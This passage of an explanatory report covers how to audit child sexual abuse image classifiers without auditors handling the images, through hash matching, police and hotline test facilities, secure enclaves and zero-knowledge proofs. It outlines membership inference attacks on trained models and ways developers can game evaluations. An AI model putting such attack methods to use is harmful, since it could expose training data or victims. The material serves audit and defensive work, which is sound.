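That is about one image in five million, so an auditor checking images at random would have had to open around 15 million for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Hash matching made the search practical as well as lawful. The total is a minimum, because a dead link leaves no image to hash and the search for unlisted images could not be exhaustive.

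The Canadian Centre for Child Protection later examined NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to train nudity detectors. Using image matching and manual review, the centre found nearly 680 images that it knew or suspected to be abusive or harmful images of minors, according to its 2025 report, *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*. More than 120 showed victims whom the centre could identify or already knew. The manual review involved staff looking at images, which a child-protection centre can do but most auditors cannot.

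The rate in NudeNet was about one image in a thousand, thousands of times higher than in LAION-5B. NudeNet's images came partly from adult pornography sites, while LAION-5B's came from the web in general. NudeNet had been available for download since June 2019, so some researchers probably held illegal images for years without knowing it.

The centre found more than 250 academic works that cited NudeNet, used it or used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 it examined more closely, 13 had used the images and 29 had relied on the trained classifier. The website that distributed the dataset removed the images after the centre complained, but this did not affect the copies researchers had already downloaded or the classifiers trained on them. If the dataset's makers had labelled the abuse images as ordinary nudity, a detector could have learned to treat them as lawful.

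Both searches used public datasets, so they did not require the developers' permission, and the developers could not choose which files to show. A similar search of a CSAM classifier's private training data would depend on the developer's cooperation.

A cooperative developer could, however, give an auditor hashes in place of the images. A hotline could compare them with its own list and report what share of the "harmful" training images it had already verified, which would be useful evidence that the labels were right. The police could compare the hashes with those of a withheld test set and remove the overlap that worried Ofcom. But as with other training records, nobody could tell from the hashes whether the developer had left any out.

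Hash matching also makes it safer to build a harmless test set. An auditor who collects millions of images from the web can have them checked against hash lists of known abuse images, as the Stanford Internet Observatory recommends for training data. A set with no matches may still contain abuse images that nobody has reported.

### Inherited errors and new images

In *Separating fact from fiction*, Sexton (2026), IWF's chief technology officer, defends hash matching as a familiar technology that companies also use to detect viruses. He writes that if a file's hash is in the database, "we know the content is an image of a child being sexually abused". This is true only if the reviewers were right about the original image and the match is not accidental. Someone who uploaded one of the 50 images that Concentrix rejected could have been reported before NCMEC removed the entry. An auditor who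 treats every match as a correct label will carry the same mistakes into the classifier's measured error rates. Perceptual hashes can also leak some information about the images they come from, so even a list of hashes needs protection.

A hash list covers only images that someone has already found and reviewed. The Tech Coalition, an industry association, describes in *Understanding CSAM detection* how companies combine hash matching with classifiers to detect new material as well. AI image generators make detecting new material more urgent, since each image they produce is new and will not be on any list until someone reports it.

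An operator might still try to measure a classifier's true positive rate by running it on uploads that match a hash list. Suppose it flags 98% of them. The classifier may have been trained on many of those images, and it might flag only 60% of new ones. If half of the abuse images on the service are new, the true positive rate is 79%, but a test on matched uploads would not reveal this. Measuring the rate on new images would require a withheld test set of newly confirmed images, which mainly the police and hotlines could supply.

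## Can the classifier be sent to the data instead?

An auditor who is not allowed to hold abuse images can send the classifier to a police force or hotline that is, and get back only the error counts. Medical researchers already work in much the same way when they analyse patients' records inside a trusted research environment, a secure computing facility that runs approved analyses and releases only checked results. Sending the classifier means the auditor never has to possess the images, but the auditor then depends on the data holder for nearly everything else, including the labels.

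### The Five Safes

Statisticians at Britain's Office for National Statistics devised the "Five Safes" in the early 2000s, a set of five questions to help them decide who could use confidential data and how. Trusted research environments now follow the Five Safes, according to *GRAIMATTER developing guidelines for the safe deployment of artificial intelligence models*, a page from DARE UK, a British programme on sensitive research data. The same questions apply to testing a classifier on abuse images.

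| | Question | Patients' records | Test on abuse images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this a proper use of the data? | The data's controller approves a study that could benefit the public | A public body approves the audit |
| Safe people | Will the users follow the rules? | Trained researchers sign an agreement | Only staff with legal permission handle the images |
| Safe settings | Does the facility prevent misuse? | Researchers cannot download records | The classifier runs on an isolated computer |
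| Safe data | How much harm could the data itself do? | Staff remove names and addresses | Nothing makes the images harmless |
| Safe outputs | Could the results reveal anything? | Staff check every table | Staff release only totals |

Nothing makes abuse images harmless, so the other controls have to be stricter than in medicine. Many medical facilities let researchers look at individual records once staff have removed the names, but an auditor of a CSAM classifier should not see the images at all.

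### How OpenSAFELY keeps researchers away from the records

OpenSAFELY, a British service that began in 2020 to study Covid-19, comes close to this stricter standard. It analyses family doctors' records for most of the population of England. The records stay in the data centres of the companies that already store them for the health service. Suppose an epidemiologist wants to know whether a drug raises the risk of stroke:

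1. She writes a definition of the data she needs, such as the age, prescriptions and strokes of every adult over 40.
2. OpenSAFELY's software generates dummy data, which describes invented patients in the same format.
3. She writes her analysis and fixes its bugs using the dummy data.
4. She submits the code, which runs on the real records inside the data centre.
5. She views the resulting tables and graphs on a secure server and asks to release the ones she needs.
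6. Two trained checkers review each one and release it if it reveals nothing about individuals.

The checkers look mainly for small numbers. A table with a single stroke patient in one age group might identify that person, so researchers remove counts of seven or fewer and round the rest. Rounding also makes it harder to identify someone by subtracting one table's counts from another's. If one table showed 48 stroke patients and another showed 47 aged 95 or under, readers would know that one patient over 95 had had a stroke.

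The method works on a large scale. OpenSAFELY's first major study covered more than 17 million adults. The service also publishes a log of the analyses researchers run on real records, with their code, so outsiders can see whether a team tried 30 versions and reported only the most striking one.

A developer could prepare a classifier for a police test in the same way, using harmless photographs as dummy data. The photographs would not have to resemble abuse images, because they would only be used to check that the software runs properly on the police computer.

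### Why is a trained model harder to release than a table?

Staff can check the results of testing a finished classifier in minutes, because they are only a few totals. Training a classifier inside the facility is harder to check because it produces a model, and nobody can tell by reading a model's weights what they reveal about the training data. The network that the Polish researchers at NASK chose for their detector, for example, is 208 megabytes.

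Some simple models contain their training data outright. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels each new item by comparing it with stored examples, so anyone who obtains the model obtains the examples. Neural networks do not store examples like this, but they can memorise some of them. A dishonest researcher could also hide records in a model's weights.

The best-known risk is membership inference, which Homer and colleagues used to find people in average gene frequencies. It works on a trained model because models are usually more confident about examples they were trained on. The attacker trains several imitation models, knowing which examples went into each, and learns how scores for training examples differ from scores for other examples. The attacker then runs the real model on a record and checks which group its score resembles.

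Suppose 80% of a classifier's harmful training images score above 0.97, but only 30% of similar images from elsewhere do. If an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that a particular image was in the training data, learning that it scores above 0.97 raises that chance to only about 2.6%. But the same model may still reveal with near certainty that a few unusual images were in the training data, so staff who test a model before releasing it should look at the worst cases as well as the average.

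A successful attack could reveal that someone was a patient at a hospital, or show an offender which images the police have. An attack that reconstructed something resembling a training image would be far worse, though this is harder with a classifier than with an image generator.

### Checking a model before it leaves

The main British guidance is DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022), from the GRAIMATTER project. It recommends that researchers say before a project starts that they want to take a model away, and that they choose a model type and settings that make memorisation less likely, because staff may be unable to make a model safe after it is trained. Before releasing the model, staff should attack it themselves, using records they know were or were not in the training data. If the risk is too high, the facility can keep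 the model and let outsiders send it queries.

SACRO (Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs), a later project, developed free tools for this work. One checks tables for small counts and gives staff a report. Another warns researchers about risky training settings, runs simulated attacks on the finished model and reports how well they worked. A person still decides whether to release the model.

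Preen and Smith, two of the developers, tested ways of predicting which models based on decision trees were vulnerable to membership inference. The riskiest combinations of settings were similar across datasets, so staff can rule them out before training. But ruling them out does not show that the remaining models are safe, and most image classifiers are neural networks, which have different settings. Simulated attacks cannot prove that a model is safe either, because one that resists all of them may still fail against a better attack.

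*Machine learning models in trusted research environments* found many unresolved issues and concluded that checking models was still a job for specialists. Work on the problem continues, and the University of Dundee's *GRAIMATTER Guidelines and Resources for AI Model Access* lists two presentations from autumn 2025 on RELEASE-AI, a framework for trusted research environments.

An auditor can avoid most of these difficulties, because an audit does not require taking a model out of the facility. To test whether retraining gives a similar classifier, the auditor could run code inside the facility that retrains it, counts how many images both versions flag and then deletes the new one. A company that wants to sell a classifier trained on police images has to take the model out, so it needs either a convincing check or permission to accept the risk.

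### Three projects that used real abuse images

Researchers have sent software to collections of abuse images in Brazil (Laranjeira and colleagues), Poland (Gutfeter and colleagues) and the United States. The American project began as a face recognition test that Grother and Ngan designed for NIST (*CHEXIA-FACE Concept, Evaluation Plan and API*, 2016).

| | Brazil | Poland | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
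| Images | 2,138, of which 836 count as CSAM by the dataset's usual definition | 19,266, of which 7,688 have full labels | Roughly 10,000, showing about 1,000 children |
| Who could see them | One federal police expert on the project | Staff of the hotline, NASK-Dyżurnet | Government staff |
| Software | Existing models that describe images | Detectors that the researchers trained | Face recognition programs from outside developers |
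| What came out | Charts of totals | Accuracy and other overall results | Error rates for each program |

#### Brazil

Laranjeira and colleagues wanted to describe a police dataset to researchers who would never see it. They ran existing models to estimate people's ages, recognise objects and rooms, and detect pornography. A police expert made random spot checks to confirm that the results belonged to the right images, and individual results never left the police servers.

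The police had already labelled the images, so their labels could also be used to test the models. OpenNSFW, a pornography detector from Yahoo, flagged 90% of the images labelled nude and 98% of those labelled as showing sex. It also flagged 5% of the images with no nudity. Other models did worse. A model that recognises places labelled a suspicious number of images as ice floes, and a closer check confirmed that these were mistakes.

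The charts also show weaknesses in the dataset. Most of the children in it have light skin, whereas most reported victims of abuse in Brazil are black and brown girls. Forensic experts told the researchers that most of the material seized in Brazil seems to come from abroad. The CSAM images show more nudity and more young children than the rest of the set. A classifier could therefore do well on this dataset by recognising only nudity or only young children, but do badly on a platform full of family photographs and adult pornography.

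Outsiders can run the same public models on other images, but they have to trust the police for the labels and totals. Laranjeira and colleagues planned an online tool that would let other researchers submit their classifiers' predictions and break down the errors by type of image. In 2022 they were still waiting for approval from the police and an ethics board.

#### Poland

Gutfeter and colleagues trained and tested their detectors on an isolated server. Their best model classified 90.17% of the images correctly, but it was trained to recognise sexually explicit images of people of any age. A complete CSAM detector would also need a model that estimates age, and that model's errors would add to those of the first.

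About 64% of the fully labelled images were explicit, so a program that called every image explicit would have been 64% accurate. A model trained only on public images of adult pornography and everyday scenes was not much more accurate, at 70.99%, so access to the real images clearly mattered.

The researchers could look at errors only on lawful images. On COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, an early version of the model mistook people eating, beds and close-ups of hands for explicit content. Adding more training images, including everyday photographs, cut the share of COCO images wrongly flagged from 1.6% to 0.8%.

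Readers can at least check the paper's arithmetic. It reports accuracy and an F1 score, which combines precision and the true positive rate, but no false positive rate for the hotline's images. If the test images had the same mix as the full set, the figures for the model without extra training data imply a false positive rate of roughly 9%. Under the same assumption, the best model's accuracy and F1 score cannot both be right. The test images may have had a different mix, or one figure may be a misprint. Publishing the numbers of true and false positives and true and false negatives would have resolved this without revealing anything about any image.

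#### The United States

The American evaluation tested programs that compare faces, which police use to identify victims and suspects. Its method would also suit a safety classifier well. According to NIST's *Face Recognition Algorithm Independent Evaluation (CHEXIA-FACE)*, any organisation worldwide could enter for free. Developers sent NIST compiled software, which a computer can run but people cannot easily read, and kept their source code private. Each developer also ran a validation package and sent in the output, and NIST checked that its copy of the software gave identical results.

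Grother and Ngan planned for NIST employees to run the programs on NIST's own machines. But Biometric Update's *Researchers say NIST biometric datasets include images of vulnerable individuals* quotes a statement that the face data stayed at the Department of Homeland Security and never went to NIST. Both could be true if NIST had machines on the department's premises. An audit report should state who held the images and who ran the software.

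NIST later added the images to its regular tests of face recognition. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, set each program's threshold so that it wrongly matched 1% of pairs of different people. They then measured how many pairs of images of the same child it failed to match. The best program, from Megvii, missed 30.1%. On visa photographs it missed only 0.36%, even though the limit on wrong matches was 100 times stricter.

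Results on easy photographs were also a poor guide to which program would do best. A program from Vocord was among the top five on visa photographs but missed 84.7% of the pairs from abuse investigations. If the police had relied on the visa results, they might have chosen it for this work.

NIST tested every developer's program on the same images, so outsiders could compare the programs fairly, which neither the Brazilian nor the Polish project allowed. But NIST ran this test only occasionally, and fewer than half of the 131 programs in the July 2019 report had a result from it. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2020) still listed the dataset in March 2020.

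### Who checks the data holder's labels?

When the police or a hotline supply both the images and the labels, their labeling mistakes count as the classifier's mistakes. Gutfeter and colleagues could not look at the images, so they assumed that some of the hotline's labels were wrong. When NIST replaced its collection of police mugshots with one that had more reliable identity labels, the measured error rates of face recognition programs fell substantially.

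A data holder may also have an interest in the result. A police force that helped to develop a classifier, or already uses it, might prefer not to find that it misses a third of new images.

An auditor could ask for reviewers from another agency with lawful access to relabel a random sample on the data holder's premises, without seeing the original labels. The data holder would then publish how often the two sets of reviewers agreed and the classifier's error rates under each set of labels. If a classifier catches 90% of harmful images by one agency's labels and 84% by the other's, readers learn more from both figures than from either alone.

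The auditor should also choose the sample by giving the data holder a random list of file numbers. Otherwise the data holder could select the clearest cases, perhaps without meaning to.

### Learning from errors that the auditor cannot see

A true positive rate does not show why a classifier missed an image. In an ordinary audit, somebody would look at the misses. In a test on abuse images, staff with legal access can look at them and assign each one to a category the auditor defined beforehand, such as "wrong label", "borderline age", "damaged file" or "no obvious reason".

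Suppose a classifier flags 774 of 860 images labeled harmful, a true positive rate of 90%. The staff examine the 86 misses and find that 30 are actually harmless. Without those 30, the rate is 774 out of 830, or about 93%. The staff should also check a sample of the 774 flagged images.

Two people should categorise each miss independently. Otherwise, a data holder could blame the classifier for errors in the holder's own labels, or excuse the classifier by calling too many cases borderline. The auditor can publish how often the two people agreed, but not the list of misses.

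Software can do some of this work without anyone seeing an image. The models that Laranjeira and colleagues used could compare the missed images with the ones the classifier caught, for example by brightness or the estimated age of the people in them. This would reveal broad patterns with little effort, but someone would still have to confirm them, because a model that wrongly detects ice floes in indoor photographs may make other mistakes.

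### How repeated tests flatter a developer

A developer who can test without limit will eventually get a good result by luck. With 860 harmful images and a true positive rate of 90%, chance typically shifts the measured rate by about one percentage point. If the developer submits 20 equally good versions with unrelated errors and publishes the best result, that result will average around 92%. With only 100 harmful images, it will average nearly 96%. Real versions of a classifier share many of their errors, so the gain would usually be smaller.

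A developer can gain more by learning from each result. If the facility revealed which images the classifier missed, the developer could adjust the next version to catch those particular images. Even overall rates provide some guidance.

Grother and Ngan built several limits into their plan. Testing had three phases, and developers were not supposed to submit a revised program until they had their results from the previous phase. Over all three phases, each developer could enter at most six programs for the basic task of comparing two faces. NIST also declined to try many settings of the same program, since that would have helped developers train on the test data. The interim results were for research, not marketing.

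Such limits slow honest developers who want to fix a fault. A facility could reduce this problem by dividing its images into two sets. Developers would get limited feedback from one set while they worked, and take a single final test on the other. A public log like OpenSAFELY's, listing every submission, would show how many attempts a developer needed to pass.

NIST let developers stay anonymous in the first two phases if they asked in time, because the task was new and difficult. Anonymity may encourage companies to take part, but it also hides early failures from customers. The public has a stronger claim to know the result when a classifier is already in use on a large platform.

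### One agency's cases are not a platform's traffic

Police datasets contain seized material and hotline datasets contain material the public reported, so neither is a random sample of what people upload to a social network. In the Polish data, 45% of the people staff marked in the images were girls and 3% were boys, so an overall true positive rate would reveal very little about how well a classifier detects the abuse of boys. One category had fewer than 50 images, too few for a precise rate.

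Several data holders could each run the same test on their own images and send the auditor their four counts, so no images would have to cross a border. The auditor should report each result separately, because a large dataset can hide a failure on a small one when the results are combined. For example, if a classifier catches 95% of 3,000 images at one agency and 75% of 300 at another, the combined rate is 93%.

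The agencies would first have to agree on labels. The Brazilian dataset's usual definition of CSAM covers children under 13, while many countries' laws protect everyone under 18. A classifier could appear to do better in one country only because that country's test left out older adolescents, the hardest cases. The agencies could avoid this by recording the estimated age group and the type of content separately, so the auditor could apply one definition to all the results.

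Adding more agencies does not help test a classifier on material that nobody has found. Platforms report what they discover to NCMEC, but they find much of it with hash lists and classifiers, so a test on this material would favour tools that resemble the ones already in use.

### The people who have to look

Nobody has to view images that already have labels in order to run a classifier on them, but people do have to view images to relabel them or study errors, and repeated exposure can cause lasting distress. If two reviewers each relabelled all 860 images in the earlier example, there would be 1,720 viewings. Examining only the 86 misses would reduce that to 172, but the reviewers could not tell how many of the other labels were wrong.

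This work also competes with investigations and victim identification. At NASK-Dyżurnet, marking every person and body part took so long that staff did it for only 40% of the collection. Laranjeira and colleagues used automatic descriptions partly to avoid giving the police more work. Money is also a constraint, as Ofcom found when it costed test facilities for the UK.

A data holder can reduce the strain on reviewers by showing images small and in greyscale, keeping sessions short, providing counselling and letting staff decline the work without giving a reason. But greyscale or blurred images can make a person's age harder to judge, so reviewers may need the original for borderline cases. Before the test starts, an auditor should decide how many viewings it needs, and use existing labels wherever two agencies have checked them independently.

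## Can cryptography or secure hardware replace trust in the tester?

When the police or a hotline run a classifier on their own images, the auditor receives a few totals and has to trust that they came from the right test. A developer that tests its own classifier has more opportunities to mislead. It can test a better model than the one it sells, leave difficult images out of the test set, or repeat the test and publish the best result. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research on a leading AI company that tried 27 private versions of a model in a public ranking and then published the top scorer. Cryptography and secure hardware can prevent much of this by providing evidence that a particular program ran on particular data.

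### Fixing the model and the test set in advance

A commitment is a fingerprint that someone publishes before a test so that they cannot swap the model or the data afterwards without being detected. The simplest kind is a cryptographic hash. The developer publishes a hash of its classifier's weight file, and the hotline publishes a hash of its test images and labels. If the developer later hands over a different file, the hashes will not match.

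A plain hash can reveal a short secret. If a hotline commits to an image's label by hashing the label alone, anyone with the hash could hash the words "harmful" and "harmless" and see which result matches. The hotline therefore hashes the label together with a long random number that nobody can guess, and reveals the number only when it needs to prove which label it chose.

The hotline can build a Merkle tree from a test set of 860 images. It hashes each image with its label and random number, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until only one is left, which it publishes. To prove to a police reviewer that an image was in the set, it needs to supply only the image, its label, its random number and ten other hashes.

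A commitment does not prove that anyone ran the model. A developer could also commit to 20 versions and mention only the one that did best, unless every commitment goes into a public log that the developer cannot edit.

### Hardware that signs what it ran

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory to keep even the computer's owner from reading it. Trask and colleagues describe how an outsider can check what runs inside. The manufacturer builds a unique secret into each chip and publishes a certificate for the signing key that the chip derives from it. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes each layer of software as it loads and signs the hashes to produce an attestation. Before sending any data, a user compares these hashes with the expected ones. Anyone can work out the expected hashes if the software's source code is public and always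 builds into identical files.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, turned this into a procedure for testing AI models:

1. The auditor and the developer check the enclave's attestation, then send it the test and the model in encrypted form.
2. The enclave runs the test and produces a single overall result.
3. The chip signs a statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data, and the enclave publishes the statement in a public log.
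4. When the model goes into service, a second enclave checks its hash against the log and signs each reply to a user.

The last step would show that the model in use is the one that was tested, which an auditor with only query access can't establish. A social network would have to run its classifier inside enclaves permanently to show this.

The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's cloud using a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, and ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. Processing 100,000 tokens (word fragments) cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on a comparable ordinary machine and $0.12 on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that usually runs AI models. The enclave roughly doubled the price, and most of the remaining difference came from not using a GPU. The enclave was also about 110 times slower than the GPU. The researchers had to compress the model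 to make it fit, which probably explains much of its lower score on a general knowledge test (51.4% against 58.9%).

Newer GPUs support enclaves themselves. Schnabl and colleagues expected these to cut the overhead to as little as five times, while Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead on one such GPU, NVIDIA's H100, below 5%. Many image classifiers would also be easier to test than a chatbot. The Polish project's 208-megabyte network, for example, is small enough to fit in an ordinary enclave without compression.

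Secure hardware moves trust from the tester to the manufacturer. Anyone who extracted a chip's secret could sign false attestations, and the manufacturer's lowest-level software is closed, so outsiders cannot rebuild it. Song (2026) adds in *FlashProve-Next* that users must rely on the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing or power use. Researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves.

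Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on hardware from different manufacturers, so that each reader can choose which attestation to trust. But the test data would leak if any one enclave failed. For abuse images, that risk outweighs the benefit, because a leak does more damage than a doubtful score. Encryption also does not settle whether a police force may upload such images to a commercial cloud. The simplest arrangement would be an enclave on police premises, which would keep the developer's model secret from the police and show the auditor which model was tested.

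### Two pilots with AI companies

In 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic tried an enclave with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes PySyft, software for working on data that its owner will not share. In place of their secrets, they used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows from a public biology dataset. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that the session took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time writing and approving the code.

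In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the first pilot with real secrets on both sides, which tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used unreleased prompts from the industry group MLCommons. The prompts covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had ever processed them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see Gemini's weights and Google could not see the prompts or the replies.

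Each side normally approves the other's code before it runs. If part of the code is secret, PySyft can hide that part and certify that it calls only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. This did not work fully for Gemini because rewriting Google's own functions would have taken too much engineering. AVERI accepted the arrangement knowing that it could not inspect all the code or restrict it to approved functions.

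Google also owned the cloud and provided the service that signed and checked the attestation. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, acknowledge that this increases the trust placed in the company. Outsiders could not reproduce the enclave's operating system, because building it requires private signing keys. An enclave's guarantee depends on the cloud provider and the chip maker not colluding, and here the cloud provider was also the company under test. The pilot protected the prompts better than an ordinary connection to Google's service would have, but an audit of a company suspected of cheating would need a different cloud and an independent attestation service.

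More public bodies may soon gain experience with these methods. NIST has announced a collaboration with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both the developer's model and the data owner's test. Trask and colleagues also mention a medical project that ran encrypted image-analysis models in Google's enclaves. That project is closer to what a test on police images would involve.

### Proofs without special hardware

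A zero-knowledge proof convinces outsiders that someone carried out a computation correctly, without revealing the private data that went into it. The person making the proof, called the prover, first turns the computation into equations between whole numbers. Neural networks, for instance, involve a great deal of rounding. To show that b is a divided by c, rounded to the nearest whole number, the prover finds a number r that satisfies

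2a + c = 2c × b + r, where 0 ≤ r < 2c

If a is 17 and c is 5, the exact answer is 3.4, so b should be 3. The left side is 39 and the right side is 30 + r, so r is 9, which is allowed. A prover who claimed that b was 4 would need r to be −1, which is not allowed.

A whole model requires a huge number of such equations. The prover encodes all the numbers as polynomials and commits to them. The verifier then asks for their values at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million points, so if the verifier picks from more than 10³⁷ points, a false computation has practically no chance of passing.

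*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to small image classifiers and film recommenders. In its system, ZKAudit, a developer commits to its training data and weights and proves that training on that data produced those weights. An auditor can then ask a question about the data or the model, and the developer returns the answer with a proof that it is correct. The system keeps the weights secret but reveals the model's design.

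The simplified arithmetic that the proofs required lowered the classifiers' accuracy by less than one percentage point. Retraining a film recommender to see how a change would affect it cost $8,456 with proofs. An audit that compared 1,020 training images with a copyright holder's work cost $108. A similar comparison could address Ofcom's worry about overlap between training and test images. The hotline would supply perceptual hashes of its test images, and the developer would prove that none of its training images matched them.

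Proving one training step on one image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision. Classifying an image takes less work than a training step, so 47.5 seconds is a cautious estimate for proving one classification at the lowest precision. At that speed, proving the results for the 3,000 harmless images needed to support a false positive rate of 0.1% would take about 40 hours on one machine.

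Zero-knowledge proofs still require one party, the prover, to have both the classifier and the images. For CSAM, the police or a hotline would have to receive the classifier and make the proof. Outsiders could then check the totals without trusting the tester to have run the test properly, but the developer would still have to trust the tester with its model.

Multi-party computation lets two sides compute a joint result without showing each other their data. It can be very expensive when neither side trusts the other to follow the rules. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimated that training an eight-layer network this way might require up to 5 petabytes of communication and $450,000 in cloud fees. A test would need much less because it involves no training.

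### How much faster are the proofs of 2026?

In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* described zero-knowledge proofs for models with tens of billions of weights as "computationally prohibitive". By November, at least three systems, including the open-source VerInf, had proved the output of models that size or larger. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which lets a company commit to a model and prove that a reply came from it. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system for models with public weights.

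| System | Model | Proved computation | Time to prove | Size of proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKAudit | MobileNet v2, a small image classifier | One training step on one image | 47.5–328 seconds | 9 kB | 0.01 seconds |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | One run of the model | 388 seconds | 183 kB | 2.4 seconds |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | 1,000 tokens | 14.3 hours | 93.6 GB | 17.7 hours |
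| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds each in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | 17 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | 134.8 MiB | 19 seconds |

The zkLLM figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The VerInf figures and FlashProve's checking time come from 智东西's *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026). The times are not directly comparable because the systems ran on different hardware and Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 16 billion of its weights for each token.

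Making a proof still takes far more computing than running the model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve, and Solberg reports 41 to 50 times for Sable. Proving every message a chatbot handles would be a heavy burden, but audits are occasional. At Sable's 6.4 cents per proof, a test on 3,000 harmless conversations of 4,096 tokens each would cost about $190 and occupy one GPU for a little over three days. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) likewise recommends full proofs for audits on request. It recommends spot checks for continuous heavy traffic, and secure hardware where the parties are willing to trust it.

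FlashProve normally checks only one token of output, which would be enough for a classifier that answers in a single word. It also hides the model's weights, whereas a company that used Sable with a secret model would reveal the weights after about 20,000 proofs.

FlashProve and Sable both prove the output of a whole-number version of the model, but companies usually run models with decimal arithmetic. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 predicted the same next token as the original at only 86.3% of positions in a standard text. A change in arithmetic could also move a classifier's score across the threshold. Song objects that such proofs describe a model nobody runs. A developer of a safety classifier could avoid this problem by deploying the whole-number version and measuring its error rates.

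Song instead proposes leaving the original model unchanged and proving that a random sample of its computation was done correctly. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half the work and still pass. Song chose these settings to catch large substitutions, such as a cheaper model, but a developer hiding false positives might need to change only ten answers in 10,000. An auditor who spot-checked 100 answers would have about a 10% chance of catching any of them. To verify a low error rate, the auditor needs proofs of nearly all the answers.

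The software that makes and checks proofs can also contain mistakes. According to Solberg, FlashProve's developers wrote a computer-checked proof that its protocol is sound, but only tested the programs that implement it.

### Proving what a model learned from

Proving a test result does not show what data the classifier was trained on. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) uses the term "Proof-of-Training-Data" for any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier of which data produced a model. For these procedures to work, the developer must keep records during training.

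*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) explains an earlier version, proof-of-learning. The developer regularly saves the model's weights, the state of the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights), and a list of the examples used since the last save. The auditor starts from one saved copy, repeats the training up to the next, and compares the results. Rounding may make them differ slightly, so the auditor has to allow some tolerance, and a dishonest developer can try to produce a false record that falls within it.

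Choi and colleagues add two safeguards. First, the developer commits in advance to the random seed for training, so it cannot pick one later to support a false account. Second, the auditor can check for temporary overfitting, the tendency of models to do unusually well on examples they have just learned from. If the developer really used a listed image between two saved copies of the model, the second copy should show this effect. In experiments, these checks caught a wide variety of attacks, including every known attack on proof-of-learning.

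Storing the records is manageable for a small classifier, since a thousand copies of a 208-megabyte model take up 208 gigabytes, plus the optimiser's data. But checking them all means repeating the whole training run. An auditor who repeats 50 of 1,000 intervals has only a 5% chance of catching a developer who used unlisted images in just one. The overfitting check can't detect those images unless the auditor already has them to test. For a CSAM classifier, the police or another lawful holder of the images would have to do the retraining. A developer that saved no intermediate copies could not be audited this way.

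Zero-knowledge proofs of training would spare the auditor this work and keep the records private. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) says the field is only beginning to produce definitions and prototypes. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) has since reported proving times of 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for language models with 0.125 to 13 billion weights. Those times are for a single challenge of 512 tokens, and a complete training run uses far more text.

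### Someone still has to examine the data

If a hotline committed to the earlier set of 860 images, 30 of them wrongly labelled harmful, a valid proof would confirm a true positive rate of 90% instead of the correct 93%. If a developer filled the test set with easy images, a valid proof might confirm 99%. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that ZKAudit does not protect against tampering with the data itself. A proof would also be valid even if the developer had obtained its training images unlawfully.

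Commitments can still make human checks more reliable. After the hotline has committed to its test set of 860 images, the auditor can use a public lottery draw to choose 100 of them. Reviewers from a second agency with lawful access then relabel those 100, and the Merkle tree proves that these are images the classifier was tested on. If 30 of the 860 labels are wrong, the sample has about a 98% chance of including at least one of them, though the reviewers still have to recognise the error.

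Relabelling cannot show which kinds of image are missing, such as images of boys, which were rare in the Polish hotline's collection. To judge whether a test set resembles what people upload to a platform, someone has to know how the hotline or police obtained the images and which kinds they seldom receive.

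## Can harmless stand-in images replace the real ones?

Lawful stand-in images can expose some of a CSAM classifier's faults, but they are much less reliable for estimating how many abuse images it misses. Researchers have used them for years because most cannot get real abuse images, and the stand-ins have helped them build useful classifiers. An audit that used only lawful images would need no police partner, secure hardware or cryptographic proof, and anyone could repeat it.

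### Splitting the problem into lawful tasks

Most stand-in images cover one part of what makes an image illegal. Abuse images show children, and a model can learn to estimate age from ordinary photographs. Many also show nudity or sex, which a model can learn to recognise from adult pornography. Police officers say that rooms and objects offer clues too, and public collections of labelled room photographs exist. *Minimizing Risk Through Minimizing Model-Data Interaction* (Coelho, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) calls these substitutes "proxy tasks". It recommends that each task also copy the conditions of police work, such as having few labelled images and ordinary computers.

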